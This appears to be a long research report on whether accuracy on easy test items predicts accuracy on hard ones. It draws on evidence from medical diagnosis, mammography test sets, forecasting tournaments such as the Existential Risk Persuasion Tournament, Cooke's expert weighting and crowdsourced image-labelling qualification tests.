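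Chess also has a shared scale of strength, because players who have never met can be compared through their results against other opponents. A rater who checks chemistry and one who checks legal arguments have no comparable contest, and even if both score 95% on a general quiz, that doesn't put their expertise on one scale. The closest parallels to chess are narrower tasks in which many raters judge the same kind of item and eventually learn the answer, such as predicting whether a program will pass its tests.

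## Does a clinician's accuracy on routine cases predict accuracy on difficult diagnoses?

Medicine resembles rating work more closely than chess does, partly because doctors often don't find out whether they were right. Radiologists who read screening mammograms often leave the follow-up tests to colleagues and may never learn which of the women they called back had cancer. But biopsies and scans can establish many patients' true diagnoses, so researchers can use those cases to test clinicians on both easy and hard items. They have published very little about whether the same clinicians do well on both. The few available figures suggest a weak positive correlation, but they come from so few hard cases that the true relationship could be much stronger.

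### Case specificity

In the 1970s, Arthur Elstein, Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka found that the same doctor could do well on one case and badly on the next. Many researchers at the time assumed that good doctors had a general problem-solving skill, but solving a case seemed to depend mainly on knowing about the particular disease. Elstein called this case specificity. If it is strong, a clinician's accuracy on one set of cases is a poor predictor of their accuracy on another, whether or not the second set is harder.

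In *How specific is case specificity?*, Norman, Bordage and colleagues (2006) measured how much of this inconsistency comes from the cases. They analysed the results of 6,342 graduating medical students on three Canadian examinations. Each examination had about 35 written cases, with one or more questions per case about gathering information, diagnosis or treatment. A student's answer can depend on overall ability, familiarity with the patient's condition, or something peculiar to the question. The variance from individual questions was .1106, compared with .0195 from cases, and differences in overall ability contributed least. About 80% of the error variance was between questions about the same patient.

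The same analysis estimated the reliability of such an examination at .54 to .58. Combined with the variances, this implies that a student's results on two questions correlate at only about .02 or .03 if the questions come from different cases, and at about .17 if they come from the same case. Cases therefore matter, but a student's result on one question is a weak predictor of their result on another, even within the same case. *Acceptability of the 8-case objective structured clinical examination of medical students*, a later study of a practical examination with eight simulated patients, found a similar pattern, with cases accounting for at most 2% of the variance.

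Kreiter and Bergus (2007), in *Case Specificity*, raised the possibility that measurement error entirely explains why clinical performance appears to vary from case to case. A student's scores vary a lot across simulated patients, partly because the checklists and rating scales are imprecise. A single case is also a very short test, so measurement error alone would make it a poor predictor of performance on the next one. Psychologists had used this variation to build theories of how doctors reason.

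The dispute matters to anyone designing a qualification test, because a longer test averages out measurement error but doesn't make up for topics it leaves out. Twenty more questions about asthma won't show who can recognise a rare tumour. Norman and colleagues' result doesn't settle the dispute, since a student can miss a question through bad luck or through not knowing that particular point. Rencic, Schuwirth and colleagues (2020), in *A situated cognition model for clinical reasoning performance assessment*, cite evidence that doctors' performance varies significantly even when they see the same case twice, which gaps in knowledge can't easily explain.

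Clinical ability also seems to be partly general. Medical students' final marks in ten clinical disciplines correlated only weakly to moderately, as case specificity predicts, but they shared a component that didn't depend on any one discipline's content. On this view, how case-specific a clinician's performance looks depends partly on their experience and the difficulty of the cases, as well as on their knowledge.

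A reliable test needs many cases. *The reliability of the College of Intensive Care Medicine* examines a test for future specialists in which each candidate assesses two real patients. The test's reliability was .42, which implies that a candidate's marks on any two patients correlate at about .27. Reaching the usual standard of .80 would take 11 patients. Adding examiners would help little, because differences between examiners accounted for only 3.5% of the variance.

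### How far accuracy falls

Clinicians' accuracy drops on harder cases, but the size of the drop varies widely. Medical Xpress' *Docs' confidence in diagnosis unrelated to diagnostic accuracy* (2013) describes an experiment in which Ashley Meyer and colleagues asked 118 American physicians to diagnose two easier and two harder written cases. In *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, Staal, Katarya and colleagues (2023) showed chest X-rays to Dutch medical interns, 116 of whom completed the study. In *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues (2019) gave 61 Brazilian final-year students 12 photographs of skin conditions.

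In *Expertise Related Changes in Resting‐State Functional Connectivity Patterns* (2026), gastroenterologists and second-year medical students diagnosed cases while in a brain scanner. In *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience*, Cartocci, Luschi and colleagues (2025) collected 2,445 judgements of pigmented spots on the face from 157 dermatologists and trainees, who also rated how difficult each spot was to judge. The last row of the table below shows how often they correctly judged whether a spot was malignant.

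| Who diagnosed what | Easier cases | Harder cases |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians, written cases | 55% | 6% |
| Interns, chest X-rays | 65% | 40% |
| Final-year students, skin photographs | 69% | 20% |
| Gastroenterologists and students, written cases | 77% | 61% |
| Dermatologists and trainees, facial spots | 82% | 63% |

The interns and the final-year students did about equally well on easier cases, but the interns were twice as accurate on harder ones. Nobody could have predicted that difference from the easier-case scores alone. This is partly because researchers define hard cases differently. Staal and colleagues called an X-ray difficult if one of three experts failed to diagnose it, while Costa Filho and colleagues used the six photographs that their students most often got wrong.

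In Meyer's experiment, physicians' accuracy was almost 50 percentage points lower on the harder cases than on the easier ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. A requester therefore can't count on raters to say which items are too hard for them.

A case can be easy or hard depending on how it is presented. Rencic and colleagues describe an experiment by Nendaz and others in which some participants read a full description of the patient, while others got only the main complaint and had to ask for the rest. With the full description, students were right 36% of the time, hospital residents 81% and experienced internists 100%. With only the complaint, they were right 10%, 47% and 59% of the time. The groups ranked in the same order both ways, but the internists' perfect score with the full description was a poor guide to their accuracy when they had to gather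 the facts themselves.

Multiple choice also makes the gap between easy and hard cases look smaller than it is. In research that Rencic and colleagues review, switching from open-ended questions to multiple choice turned wrong answers into right ones about 14% of the time, mostly on harder questions, and right answers into wrong ones about 6% of the time, mostly on easier questions.

### The same clinician on both kinds of case

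Group averages don't show whether the clinicians who do well on routine cases also do well on difficult ones. Researchers rarely publish the correlation between clinicians' scores on the two, but a few papers give enough detail to calculate it.

Staal and colleagues report a *t* statistic for the difference between easy and difficult cases, which reveals how much that difference varied from intern to intern. If $s_E$ and $s_H$ are the standard deviations of the easy and hard scores and $s_D$ is the standard deviation of the difference between them, the correlation is

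$$r = \frac{s_E^2 + s_H^2 - s_D^2}{2 s_E s_H}$$

The correlation is about .34, so interns who did better on the easy X-rays tended to do better on the difficult ones, but not reliably.

The true correlation could be far stronger, because each intern saw only two difficult X-rays, too few to measure accuracy reliably. A standard formula for estimating reliability from the spread of scores gives about .58 for the eight easy X-rays and .25 for the two difficult ones. Correcting for this unreliability raises the correlation from .34 to about .9. But with only 116 interns, the 95% confidence interval for the corrected figure runs from about .4 to above 1. The formula also assumes that X-rays in the same group were equally hard. If they weren't, the corrected figure is too high. About two-thirds of the interns had practised with feedback, so part of the correlation may only reflect the difference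 between those who had practised and those who hadn't.

The skin photographs give lower correlations. The published standard deviations imply .24 among the 28 students who worked as usual and .10 among the 33 asked to reflect on each diagnosis. However, the hard half of the test probably couldn't distinguish stronger students from weaker ones. In the first group, luck alone could have produced a standard deviation of up to 15 percentage points in the hard scores, and the actual one was 13. With scores this noisy, the correlations would be close to zero even if easy and hard diagnoses took exactly the same skill.

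Twelve hard cases per person may be too few to distinguish stronger diagnosticians from weaker ones. Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues (2021), in *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, gave 69 trainee general practitioners 12 fairly hard written cases. Their accuracy averaged 42%, with a standard deviation of 13 points, but chance alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 14. All the trainees were in the first year of the same programme, so they may have been similar in ability. Comparing accuracy on easy and hard cases within such a group would take dozens of hard cases per person, and probably several hundred people.

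### Radiologists' test sets

Much more data is available on whether radiologists' test results match their accuracy in everyday work. A typical test set contains 60 to 110 mammograms with known outcomes and far more cancers than a radiologist would normally see. Researchers compare test and everyday results on sensitivity, the share of women with cancer whom the radiologist calls back, and specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the radiologist doesn't call back.

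*Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set* (Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues, 2017) comes closest to addressing the question of easy and hard items, because its test sets varied in difficulty. The researchers randomly assigned 83 American radiologists to one of four sets, and 48 of them later took a fifth. Experts had classed 33% of the cancers in the harder sets as subtle and 20% as obvious, compared with 13% and 33% in the easier sets. The table shows how well radiologists' ranks on the test matched their ranks in practice.

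| Test sets | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Easier cancers | .04 | −.05 |
| Harder cancers | .13 | .26 |
| Harder cancers, and fewer of them | .37 | .28 |

Miglioretti and colleagues' explanation amounts to a ceiling effect, since most radiologists find the obvious cancers. The effect is even clearer in *Explainable transfer learning ensemble AI model for lung ultrasound pneumothorax detection*, where 11 clinicians looked for collapsed lungs in 48 ultrasound cases. All 11 got the same 18 cases right, although their overall accuracy ranged from 65% to 94%.

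The mammography results are weaker evidence for hard tests than the table suggests. The first four sets had 91 of their 109 cases in common, and the confidence intervals for easier and harder sets overlap. The results also vary erratically from set to set. The correlation for sensitivity was −.51 among 15 radiologists on one harder set with many cancers, and .38 among 11 on an easier set with just as many. Miglioretti and colleagues couldn't explain why sets with fewer cancers would be more predictive.

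The everyday work in this study was also easier than the test. On average, radiologists had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 91% in practice, compared with 69% and 74% on the test when experts' decisions were the answer key. The results therefore show how well a hard test predicts performance on mostly routine work, whereas a requester usually wants to predict performance on hard work from an easy test.

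Measurements of everyday accuracy are noisy too. The radiologists in the analysis of sensitivity for the first four sets had each read an average of only 26 mammograms with cancer in three years. With 26 cancers, the estimate for a radiologist whose true sensitivity is 87% has a standard error of nearly 7 percentage points. Smaller studies have had mixed results, perhaps for the same reason. Rutter and Taplin (2000) found a correlation of .41 for specificity among 27 radiologists but no evidence of one for sensitivity. Two other studies, of 20 and 39 readers, found correlations between about .3 and .6, but on different measures.

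Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, avoided some of this noise by having ten expert readers reread 200 mammograms they had already judged in their clinics. Agreement between the old and new decisions was .69 to .73 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the .77 for other experts who read one set twice under identical conditions. Readers therefore seem to behave in a test much as they do at work. But the study compared each reader's old and new decisions on the same images, so it doesn't show whether the test would rank readers correctly, or whether their accuracy on these images predicts their accuracy on harder ones.

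The largest body of evidence comes from PERFORMS, a British scheme that regularly sends sets of 60 challenging mammograms to everyone who reads mammograms for the national screening programme. Among 452 readers, test results and everyday results over three years correlated at .18 for the rate of cancers detected, .15 for the rate of women called back, and .26 for the share of those called back who had cancer. The 56 readers with exceptionally poor test results found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women in their everyday work, against 7.9 for everyone else. *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual's PERFORMS data?* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2019) likewise found that readers with high detection rates in practice had better test scores than those who found few cancers and called back many healthy women.

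The tests may measure real skill fairly well despite correlations of around .2, because few readers see enough cancers to have a reliable detection rate. For someone who read the minimum of 4,500 mammograms, luck alone would give a standard deviation of about 1.3 cancers per 1,000, and the actual standard deviation across all readers was 1.55. Range restriction probably lowered the correlations further, since all the readers were qualified and working. The tests would still be a poor basis for choosing between two ordinary readers, but they are more useful for finding the few who are doing badly. Michalopoulou, Darker and colleagues (2025), in *Breast imaging readers’ performance in the PERFORMS test-set based assessment scheme*, identified 2.7% of readers in an international trial as having extremely low cancer detection.

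### Certification and patient outcomes

Doctors must also pass licensing examinations, and many take further ones to become certified specialists. Patients' outcomes could help show whether doctors who score well are better at difficult medicine, but outcomes depend on much besides the doctor. *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* (2025) compares scores on the three-part American licensing examination with deaths in hospital among patients with five common conditions. Differences between physicians accounted for only 5% of the variability in the likelihood of death, and differences between hospitals for 12%. Even a test that measured each physician's contribution perfectly could therefore correlate with mortality at no more than about .22. A test that correlated with that contribution at .40, which is good by the standards of employment testing, would correlate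 with mortality at about .09.

*Impact of medical oncologist certification on survival outcomes in metastatic colorectal cancer*, a Japanese study from 2026, includes an easily checked measure of routine competence: whether doctors gave standard treatment. Certified and uncertified doctors did so almost equally often, in 97.0% and 96.9% of cases. Yet among 358 patients with advanced bowel cancer, median survival was 36.5 months for those with a certified doctor and 30.7 months for the rest. Certified doctors may have been better at the decisions that guidelines don't settle. They may also have had healthier patients or better hospitals, which statistical adjustment for age, the spread of the cancer and other factors can't rule out.

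*Trends in the Outcomes of Advanced Hepatobiliary‐Pancreatic Surgery* covers difficult operations on the liver and pancreas in Japan. Certified surgeons' patients had lower mortality than uncertified surgeons' patients, and by 2020 their adjusted odds of death were about a fifth lower. This fits the idea that certification identifies surgeons who are good at difficult operations, but surgeons don't earn this certification by answering easy questions. Neither Japanese study compares doctors' examination scores, overall or on the easier questions, with their patients' outcomes.

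### Experience and atypical cases

Doctors diagnose most common conditions quickly, by matching the patient to earlier ones they remember. Costa Filho and colleagues explain that this usually works, but that only a more careful analysis will correct a wrong first impression. Experience should therefore help most when a patient looks like previous patients with the same disease. A patient with an atypical form of the disease may look more like previous patients with a different disease, and a doctor who has seen many of those patients may be more likely to misdiagnose this one.

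The evidence on facial spots fits this account, though not conclusively. Dermatologists with one to four years' experience using a dermatoscope (a magnifying instrument for examining skin) correctly judged whether a spot was malignant 71.5% of the time, compared with 71.1% for those with more than eight years' experience. Cartocci and colleagues conclude that experience matters more for recognising easy cases than for average accuracy. But each participant decided which cases were easy, and beginners rated nearly twice as many as difficult, so the groups' easy cases differed. In another study, of patients with nonspecific complaints, more experienced doctors tended to be less accurate (correlation −.25).

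Specialist training seems to predict accuracy on hard cases better than years of practice does. In the brain-scanner study, gastroenterologists got 77% of cases right and students 62%. There was no sign that this lead was smaller on hard cases than on easy ones, but with only 38 participants the study could have missed a moderate difference. *Assessing the validity of an OSCE* tested ten trainee doctors, in either endocrinology or general internal medicine, on five rare, urgent or complex hormonal conditions. Specialty accounted for 59% of the variance in scores, and differences between trainees in the same specialty for only 10%. These figures imply that scores on any two conditions correlated at about .80 across all ten trainees but only about .37 within a specialty. A test that ranks a mixed group well can therefore be much less useful within a uniform one, as with Hattie's pupils from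 ten school grades.

Experience may improve accuracy on hard cases more when it comes with feedback. Readers in the British screening programme see the correct answers after each PERFORMS set. *How new readers perform as compared to more experienced readers* (Chen, 2016) reports that 59 newcomers found 72% of the cancers in a difficult set, while 726 experienced readers found 86%. Some of that gap may reflect newcomers' greater reluctance to flag cancer rather than less skill, since they correctly cleared slightly more of the healthy women (86% against 84%). Staal and colleagues provide cleaner evidence that feedback helps, because they assigned it at random. Interns who learned whether they were right on 20 practice X-rays then correctly diagnosed 65% of the next ten, compared with 49% for those who practised without feedback. The test included only two difficult X-rays, so it is unclear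 how much of this benefit extends to hard cases.

Taking more care helps less on hard cases than on easy ones, at least for students. In Costa Filho and colleagues' study, students who reflected on the evidence for and against each diagnosis got 77% of the easier photographs right, compared with 60% for those who did a crossword instead. On the harder photographs, the figures were 23% and 17%. The students who reflected had started about five percentage points ahead overall, so reflection doesn't explain the whole difference. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if students missed the harder diagnoses mainly because they didn't know enough, like the careful raters who know little in the earlier example.

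## Do good forecasters stay good on harder and longer-range questions?

People who forecast elections, prices or wars usually find out whether they were right, so researchers can compare the same people's accuracy across different sets of questions. Good forecasters tend to stay good, at least on questions whose outcomes are known within months. Nobody knows whether they are also better at questions about the next several decades, because those outcomes aren't known yet.

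### Tournaments and the Brier score

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, an American government agency, launched a forecasting tournament in which several research teams recruited people to put probabilities on the same geopolitical questions. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, placed the top 2% of its forecasters in teams of "superforecasters" each year.

Tournaments usually grade forecasts with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors across a question's possible outcomes:

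$$B = \sum_c (f_c - o_c)^2$$

Here $f_c$ is the probability the forecaster gave to outcome $c$, and $o_c$ is 1 if that outcome happened and 0 if it didn't. Scores run from 0 (perfect) to 2. On a yes/no question, a forecaster who says 50% scores 0.5 whatever happens. One who says 90% scores 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it doesn't.

Forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely expects a score of 0.42 from saying 70% and 0.60 from claiming certainty (lower is better). But if the event doesn't happen, a 70% forecast scores 0.98, which is worse than saying 50%, even if 70% was the right probability. It therefore takes many questions to separate skill from luck.

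### Predicting accuracy from past accuracy

Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (*Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, 2021) followed 326 volunteers through a later 188-question tournament that ran from March to November 2018. Before making any forecasts, the volunteers spent about 51 minutes on tests of reasoning, thinking style and political knowledge. Their test results, together with age, gender and education, explained 14% of the variance in accuracy between forecasters.

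The researchers then sorted the questions by when they resolved. They used each person's record on the first 10, 20 and so on up to 80 questions, along with the test results, to predict accuracy on the remaining 108. Once 20 questions had resolved, the record predicted accuracy better than intelligence and the other traits did, at first mainly because it included how many forecasts each person had made. Past accuracy became the best single predictor only after about 40 questions.

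After 80 questions, the share of variance explained depended on how the researchers scored past accuracy. An item response model that accounted for each question's difficulty and discrimination, and for how early people made their forecasts, explained 57%. A simpler score that only compared people with others on the same question explained 34%. Adjusting a simple average for timing raised its share to 41%. Timing matters because forecasting gets easier as the resolution date approaches, so someone who always answers late can look more skilled than someone who answers early.

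A second season with 547 paid workers from Mechanical Turk gave similar results but took more questions to reach them. The item response version explained 35% of the variance after 80 questions and 53% after 200. Education was a good predictor among the volunteers but of little use here, probably because of range restriction again, since only 11% of the workers had a degree.

These results show that forecasting skill is stable, but not that it carries over to harder questions. The later questions came from the same tournament as the earlier ones, and the researchers ordered them by date, not difficulty. All the questions were also short-range, staying open for 68 days on average.

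When the researchers combined everyone's forecasts, giving more weight to the better forecasters also improved accuracy only modestly, by 0.09 to 0.16 standard deviations in the first season. Any reasonable measure of skill produced most of that gain, and more elaborate measures added little.

### What weighting the questions adds

Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2016), in *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments*, tested how well a short forecasting record predicts accuracy on other forecasts. They took 241 of the Good Judgment Project's most active forecasters, estimated the ability of a tenth of them from ten forecasts each, and compared the estimates with those people's results on 66 other forecasts. Plain Brier scores from the two sets correlated at .48. Standardising the scores within each question raised the correlation to .59, and an item response model raised it to .73.

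Each method's scores were used to predict later scores from the same method, so the .73 is not necessarily the large improvement it appears to be. The item response model rewards bold forecasts that turn out right and penalises bold mistakes only lightly, whereas the Brier score penalises them heavily. The model's scores could therefore be very consistent while measuring something other than accuracy as the tournament defined it.

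Bo, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *An IRT forecasting model*, used three years of data to predict 130 forecasters' Brier scores in the fourth year. Past Brier scores explained 37% of the variance, and estimates from Merkle and colleagues' model explained 7%. Bo and colleagues' own model, which weights each question's Brier score by how well the question separates forecasters, explained 39%. Weighting the questions therefore improved very little on plain Brier scores from three years of forecasts. It may help more when records are short or people have answered different questions.

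Even the 37% may overstate how stable individual skill is. Many of the forecasters were superforecasters, who worked in elite teams and could learn from their teammates. *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, a reanalysis of the first two years, found that superforecasters also differed from everyone else in traits related to strategic responding. It is therefore hard to tell what their better performance consists of.

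### Which questions separate forecasters

In the chess studies, harder positions separated strong players from weak ones better than easy positions did, with a few exceptions. In forecasting, the questions with the worst scores often barely separate good forecasters from bad ones. Merkle and colleagues had two experts rate how surprising each outcome would have been to an informed observer. Questions with more surprising outcomes tended to have lower discrimination, although the correlation was only −.26.

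Bo and colleagues found a similar pattern in 157 yes/no questions. Their model fitted 22 of these poorly, and those 22 had an average discrimination of 0.3, compared with 2.3 for all the questions. The poorly fitting questions included 13 of the 32 that ended in a change from the status quo, but only 7 of the 120 that ended without one.

Suppose a government has a 5% chance of falling this year. A well-informed forecaster says 5%, and an uninformed one says 50%. If the government falls, the first scores 1.81 and the second 0.50, where lower is better. The question then has negative discrimination, because the better-informed forecaster scored worse. Bo and colleagues' model requires discrimination to be positive, so it would give such a question a value close to zero instead of a negative one.

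A forecasting question can therefore be hard because it takes research and careful reasoning, or because the outcome was a fluke. Only the first kind resembles a long proof or a difficult X-ray, where the answer already exists and a skilled person could find it. Questions with surprising outcomes are poor at distinguishing good forecasters from bad ones, which is a reason not to judge forecasters by a few dramatic outcomes. But this is weak evidence that hard rating items would also be poor at distinguishing good raters from bad ones.

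There were also few hard questions. By the model's estimates, only 15 of the 157 had a difficulty above the average forecaster's expertise. Both models assume that each forecaster has a single ability. Merkle and colleagues suggest that long-range forecasting might be a separate ability, but their analysis doesn't test this. They also acknowledge that their model can predict how forecasters will rank but not how accurate they will be.

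### The Forecasting Proficiency Test

A tournament takes months to identify good forecasters. It takes around 100 questions to distinguish consistently accurate people from lucky ones, according to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a post in the newsletter *Telling the Future*. A team led by the psychologist Mark Himmelstein developed a shorter test of the same name at the Forecasting Research Institute. It combines real forecasting questions with puzzles that have known answers. Some puzzles test whether people recognize that 1 in 10 is a better chance than 9 in 100, and others test whether they correctly revise a probability when new information arrives.

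In an early version, the puzzles alone explained about 40% of the variance in people's forecasting performance elsewhere, a correlation of about .63. Adding forecasting questions raised the variance explained to more than 60%. The puzzle result is some of the best evidence so far that accuracy on checkable items can predict accuracy on questions nobody can check at the time. The correlation is far above the typical validity of employment tests, though the puzzles were chosen to exercise the kinds of reasoning that forecasting needs.

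The latest version of *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* reports that a one-hour test explains 75% of the variance in accuracy across a wide variety of events. The top 20% of people tested forecast about as accurately as established superforecasters. Two-thirds of superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile, so admitting only the top quarter to a tournament would have excluded about a third of them. The hour doesn't include the wait for the forecasting questions to resolve, which takes a month or more.

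The early version of the test was better at identifying the worst forecasters than the best ones, as expected from a test with too few hard items. In *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024) propose choosing each person's next puzzle based on their performance so far, so that strong forecasters get harder ones. Their procedure treats proficiency as a single number, an assumption they call "surely incorrect", but they expect one number to predict accuracy better than several noisier ones.

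Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues, in *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, fitted an item response model to the forecasts of 1,194 people who took part in the test's development. People gave a range of values for quantities such as food price inflation, and the model assumes that the spread of a person's errors on a question is

$$\sigma_{ji} = \frac{\sigma_i}{e^{a_i\theta_j}}$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the question's difficulty, $a_i$ its discrimination and $\theta_j$ the person's ability. If two questions have the same discrimination, extra ability shrinks errors by the same proportion on both, much as extra rating points did in chess. Harder questions measured the more skilled forecasters better.

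This model measures each person's errors around the crowd's typical error, not around the right answer. Setti and colleagues explain that people get the highest possible ability estimate when their forecasts match the ones the model expects. If most people predict inflation of 2% and it turns out to be 5%, someone who correctly said 5% gets a lower estimate than someone who said 2%. The estimates still predicted accuracy on other questions well, so this may do little harm on ordinary questions, but it would do more harm on questions that most people get wrong.

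The validation also tested only short-range forecasts. The study had seven weekly waves, and the questions resolved about a month after the last one, so nobody forecast more than about three months ahead.

### Cooke's method

Engineers and scientists who need expert opinion on risks, such as a volcano erupting or a dam failing, often can't wait for the outcome. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way of weighting experts that works much like a qualification test. The organisers first ask each expert about ten or more quantities in the expert's field whose true values the organisers know or will soon learn. For each quantity, the expert gives a best guess and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.

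Cooke's method scores the answers in two ways. Statistical accuracy measures how plausible the results would be if the expert's stated probabilities were right. Over ten questions, about one true value should fall outside the 90% ranges. If four do, the expert is probably overconfident, since someone whose ranges were right would miss four or more only about 1.3% of the time. The second score, information, is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if statistical accuracy falls below a cut-off. Organisers then use the weights to combine the experts' answers to the questions of real interest.

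The test items in this method needn't be easy, because the organisers want to find out whether the experts know how uncertain they are and don't expect them to know the exact values. A requester could borrow this idea by asking raters for their confidence as well as their answers.

Researchers have long disputed whether the weights improve on a simple average of the experts' answers. Calculating the weights and judging the results on the same questions gives the weighted average an unfair advantage, so researchers calculate the weights from some of the known-answer questions and check the results on the rest. Robert Clemen's *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008) found no clear advantage for the weights on this kind of check.

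Abigail Colson and Roger Cooke reached a more favourable conclusion in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017). In 33 studies, they calculated experts' weights from 80% of the known-answer questions and tested them on the other 20%. The weighted combination beat the equal-weighted one in 26 studies on an index that multiplies statistical accuracy by information. It scored higher because its ranges were much narrower, although its statistical accuracy was lower on average. Whether this is a success depends on how much one values precise answers that are somewhat less reliable.

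Himmelstein and colleagues tried a limited version of the idea with their political knowledge quiz. They asked people how confident they were in their true/false answers and used each person's overconfidence to predict forecasting accuracy. The results were inconsistent, but the quiz had a reliability of only .44 among the volunteers, and a shortened version had a reliability of 0 among the paid workers.

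Even the favourable evidence is about how well forecasters' accuracy on some questions with known answers predicts their accuracy on others. The questions of real interest often won't resolve for decades, if ever. If they differ systematically from the test questions, checking accuracy on held-out test questions won't reveal the difference.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Questions about human extinction are an extreme case of hard, long-range questions. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants, who were either superforecasters or experts on the risks involved. They answered 172 questions about artificial intelligence (AI), climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, with time horizons from a couple of years to the end of the century. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and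 colleagues (2025) report that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about the long-run threat from AI, and that months of discussion changed neither group's forecasts much.

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved, and the institute published its assessment in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, reports that correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of various long-run risks were all close to zero. Strong correlations might have been a reason to trust the camp that the better short-run forecasters sided with.

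This result measures whether short-run accuracy correlates with people's beliefs about long-run risks, but not whether it correlates with the accuracy of those beliefs. Suppose the true risk of some catastrophe is 5%. Four people with good short-run records estimate it at 4%, 5%, 5% and 6%, while four with poor records estimate it at 1%, 2%, 8% and 9%. Both groups average 5%, so short-run accuracy has no correlation with the size of the estimate, even though the people with good records are much closer to the truth. The correlation could also be zero if short-run skill were useless for long-run questions.

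The finding shows only that short-run records don't currently help settle the dispute between optimists and pessimists, which is roughly the Forecasting Research Institute's own conclusion. Short-run skill may still carry over to longer-range questions. A strong correlation would have shown which camp the better short-run forecasters favoured, but it wouldn't have proved that camp right.

The short-run scores were also an imprecise measure of skill. Average accuracy differed by only 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups of participants, and the difference was not statistically significant. The scores were based on 38 questions, which is few by forecasting standards, particularly when several depend on the same trend. Noise in the scores would pull the correlations towards zero, as would any narrowness in the range of skill.

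The equal averages hide differences between subjects. On four measures of AI progress, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. These results are weak evidence that the experts are also more likely to be right about the risks of AI. Anyone who expected fast progress would have done well on all four measures, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four, and expecting fast progress is different from judging correctly how dangerous it will be. On climate technology, the experts did worse than the superforecasters, overestimating the progress of green hydrogen and carbon capture by more.

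The tournament offers better evidence about questions with horizons of up to three years. Superforecasters earned their title mostly on geopolitical questions that resolved within months. On these longer questions, they and the experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. This suggests that people selected for accuracy on short-range questions also forecast better on somewhat longer-range ones, though the public may also have tried less hard.

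The participants' accuracy was less impressive. Individually, they failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, far more than choosing the best group over the worst would have.

The next questions will resolve in 2030. The institute plans to use them to compare people's accuracy over two or three years with their accuracy over five to eight. This would directly test whether the forecasters' ranking holds over longer horizons. The extinction questions may never provide such a test. If the century ends without a catastrophe, someone who put the risk at 1% will have a Brier score of 0.0002, and someone who said 6% will have 0.0072. Scores that close on a single question would be almost no evidence of which person had judged the risk better.

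## Do easy tests pick out crowd workers who do better on hard tasks?

Requesters on crowdsourcing platforms rely heavily on easy tests, but researchers have seldom checked whether the people who pass them do better on hard tasks. The most direct experiment suggests that they do, and that people who pass a hard test do even better. That experiment was small, though, and its results have several possible explanations.

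### Two tests and two cattle tasks

In *Exploring Effectiveness of Inter-Microtask Qualification Tests in Crowdsourcing* (2020), Morinaga, Saito and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers label images from cameras on livestock farms. In the easy task, workers said whether they could see a balloon-like fetal membrane near a cow's hindquarters. In the hard task, they said whether one cow was mounting another and, if not, chose one of four labels describing how many cows the image showed and whether any were partly hidden.

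Each task had its own qualification test. To pass, workers had to label at least eight of ten images correctly on the easy test, or at least five of seven on the hard test. The researchers gave each task to workers who had passed one of the tests, to workers who had taken neither, and to workers with Amazon's Masters badge, a general certification with no clear criteria. Three workers labelled each image, and the researchers combined their answers with a version of Dawid and Skene's method. The table shows the accuracy of the combined labels, with the number of workers in brackets.

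| Workers | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 91.3% (194) | 64.5% (40) |
| Passed the easy test | 93.2% (26) | 71.7% (17) |
| Passed the hard test | 96.4% (16) | 76.1% (19) |
| Masters badge | 94.4% (24) | 52.8% (26) |

Compared with no test, the easy test cut errors by about a fifth on both tasks. The hard test cut them by a third on the hard task and by nearly three-fifths on the easy one. The hard test therefore worked best for both tasks, although Morinaga and colleagues had expected each test to work best for its own task.

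Passing the easy test did not show how accurate workers would be on the hard task. Labels from workers who passed it were 93.2% accurate on the easy task but only 71.7% accurate on the hard one. Even among workers who passed the hard test, almost a quarter of the hard labels were wrong.

### Why the hard test selected better

Morinaga and colleagues suggest that the tests may measure how diligently people answer as well as whether they can do a particular task. That would explain why a test about mounting helped with a task about membranes, but so would a general skill at judging cattle images.

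The hard test was also better at keeping out people who guessed. Someone clicking at random would pass the easy test about 5.5% of the time, but the hard test about 0.5% of the time because it had five labels to choose from. The hard test could also separate good workers from mediocre ones among those who were trying. A worker with 80% accuracy on such images would pass 85% of the time, and one with 60% accuracy would pass 42% of the time. The easy test would pass nearly everyone who was trying. A worker with 90% accuracy on its images would pass 93% of the time.

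Diligence also matters more when there are more labels. Suppose a worker who could get 65% of the hard images right clicks at random on a tenth of them. The worker's accuracy falls by 4.5 percentage points with five labels, but by only 1.5 with two. Removing careless workers might therefore account for much of the improvement on the hard cattle task, but it would help less on an equally hard choice between two answers.

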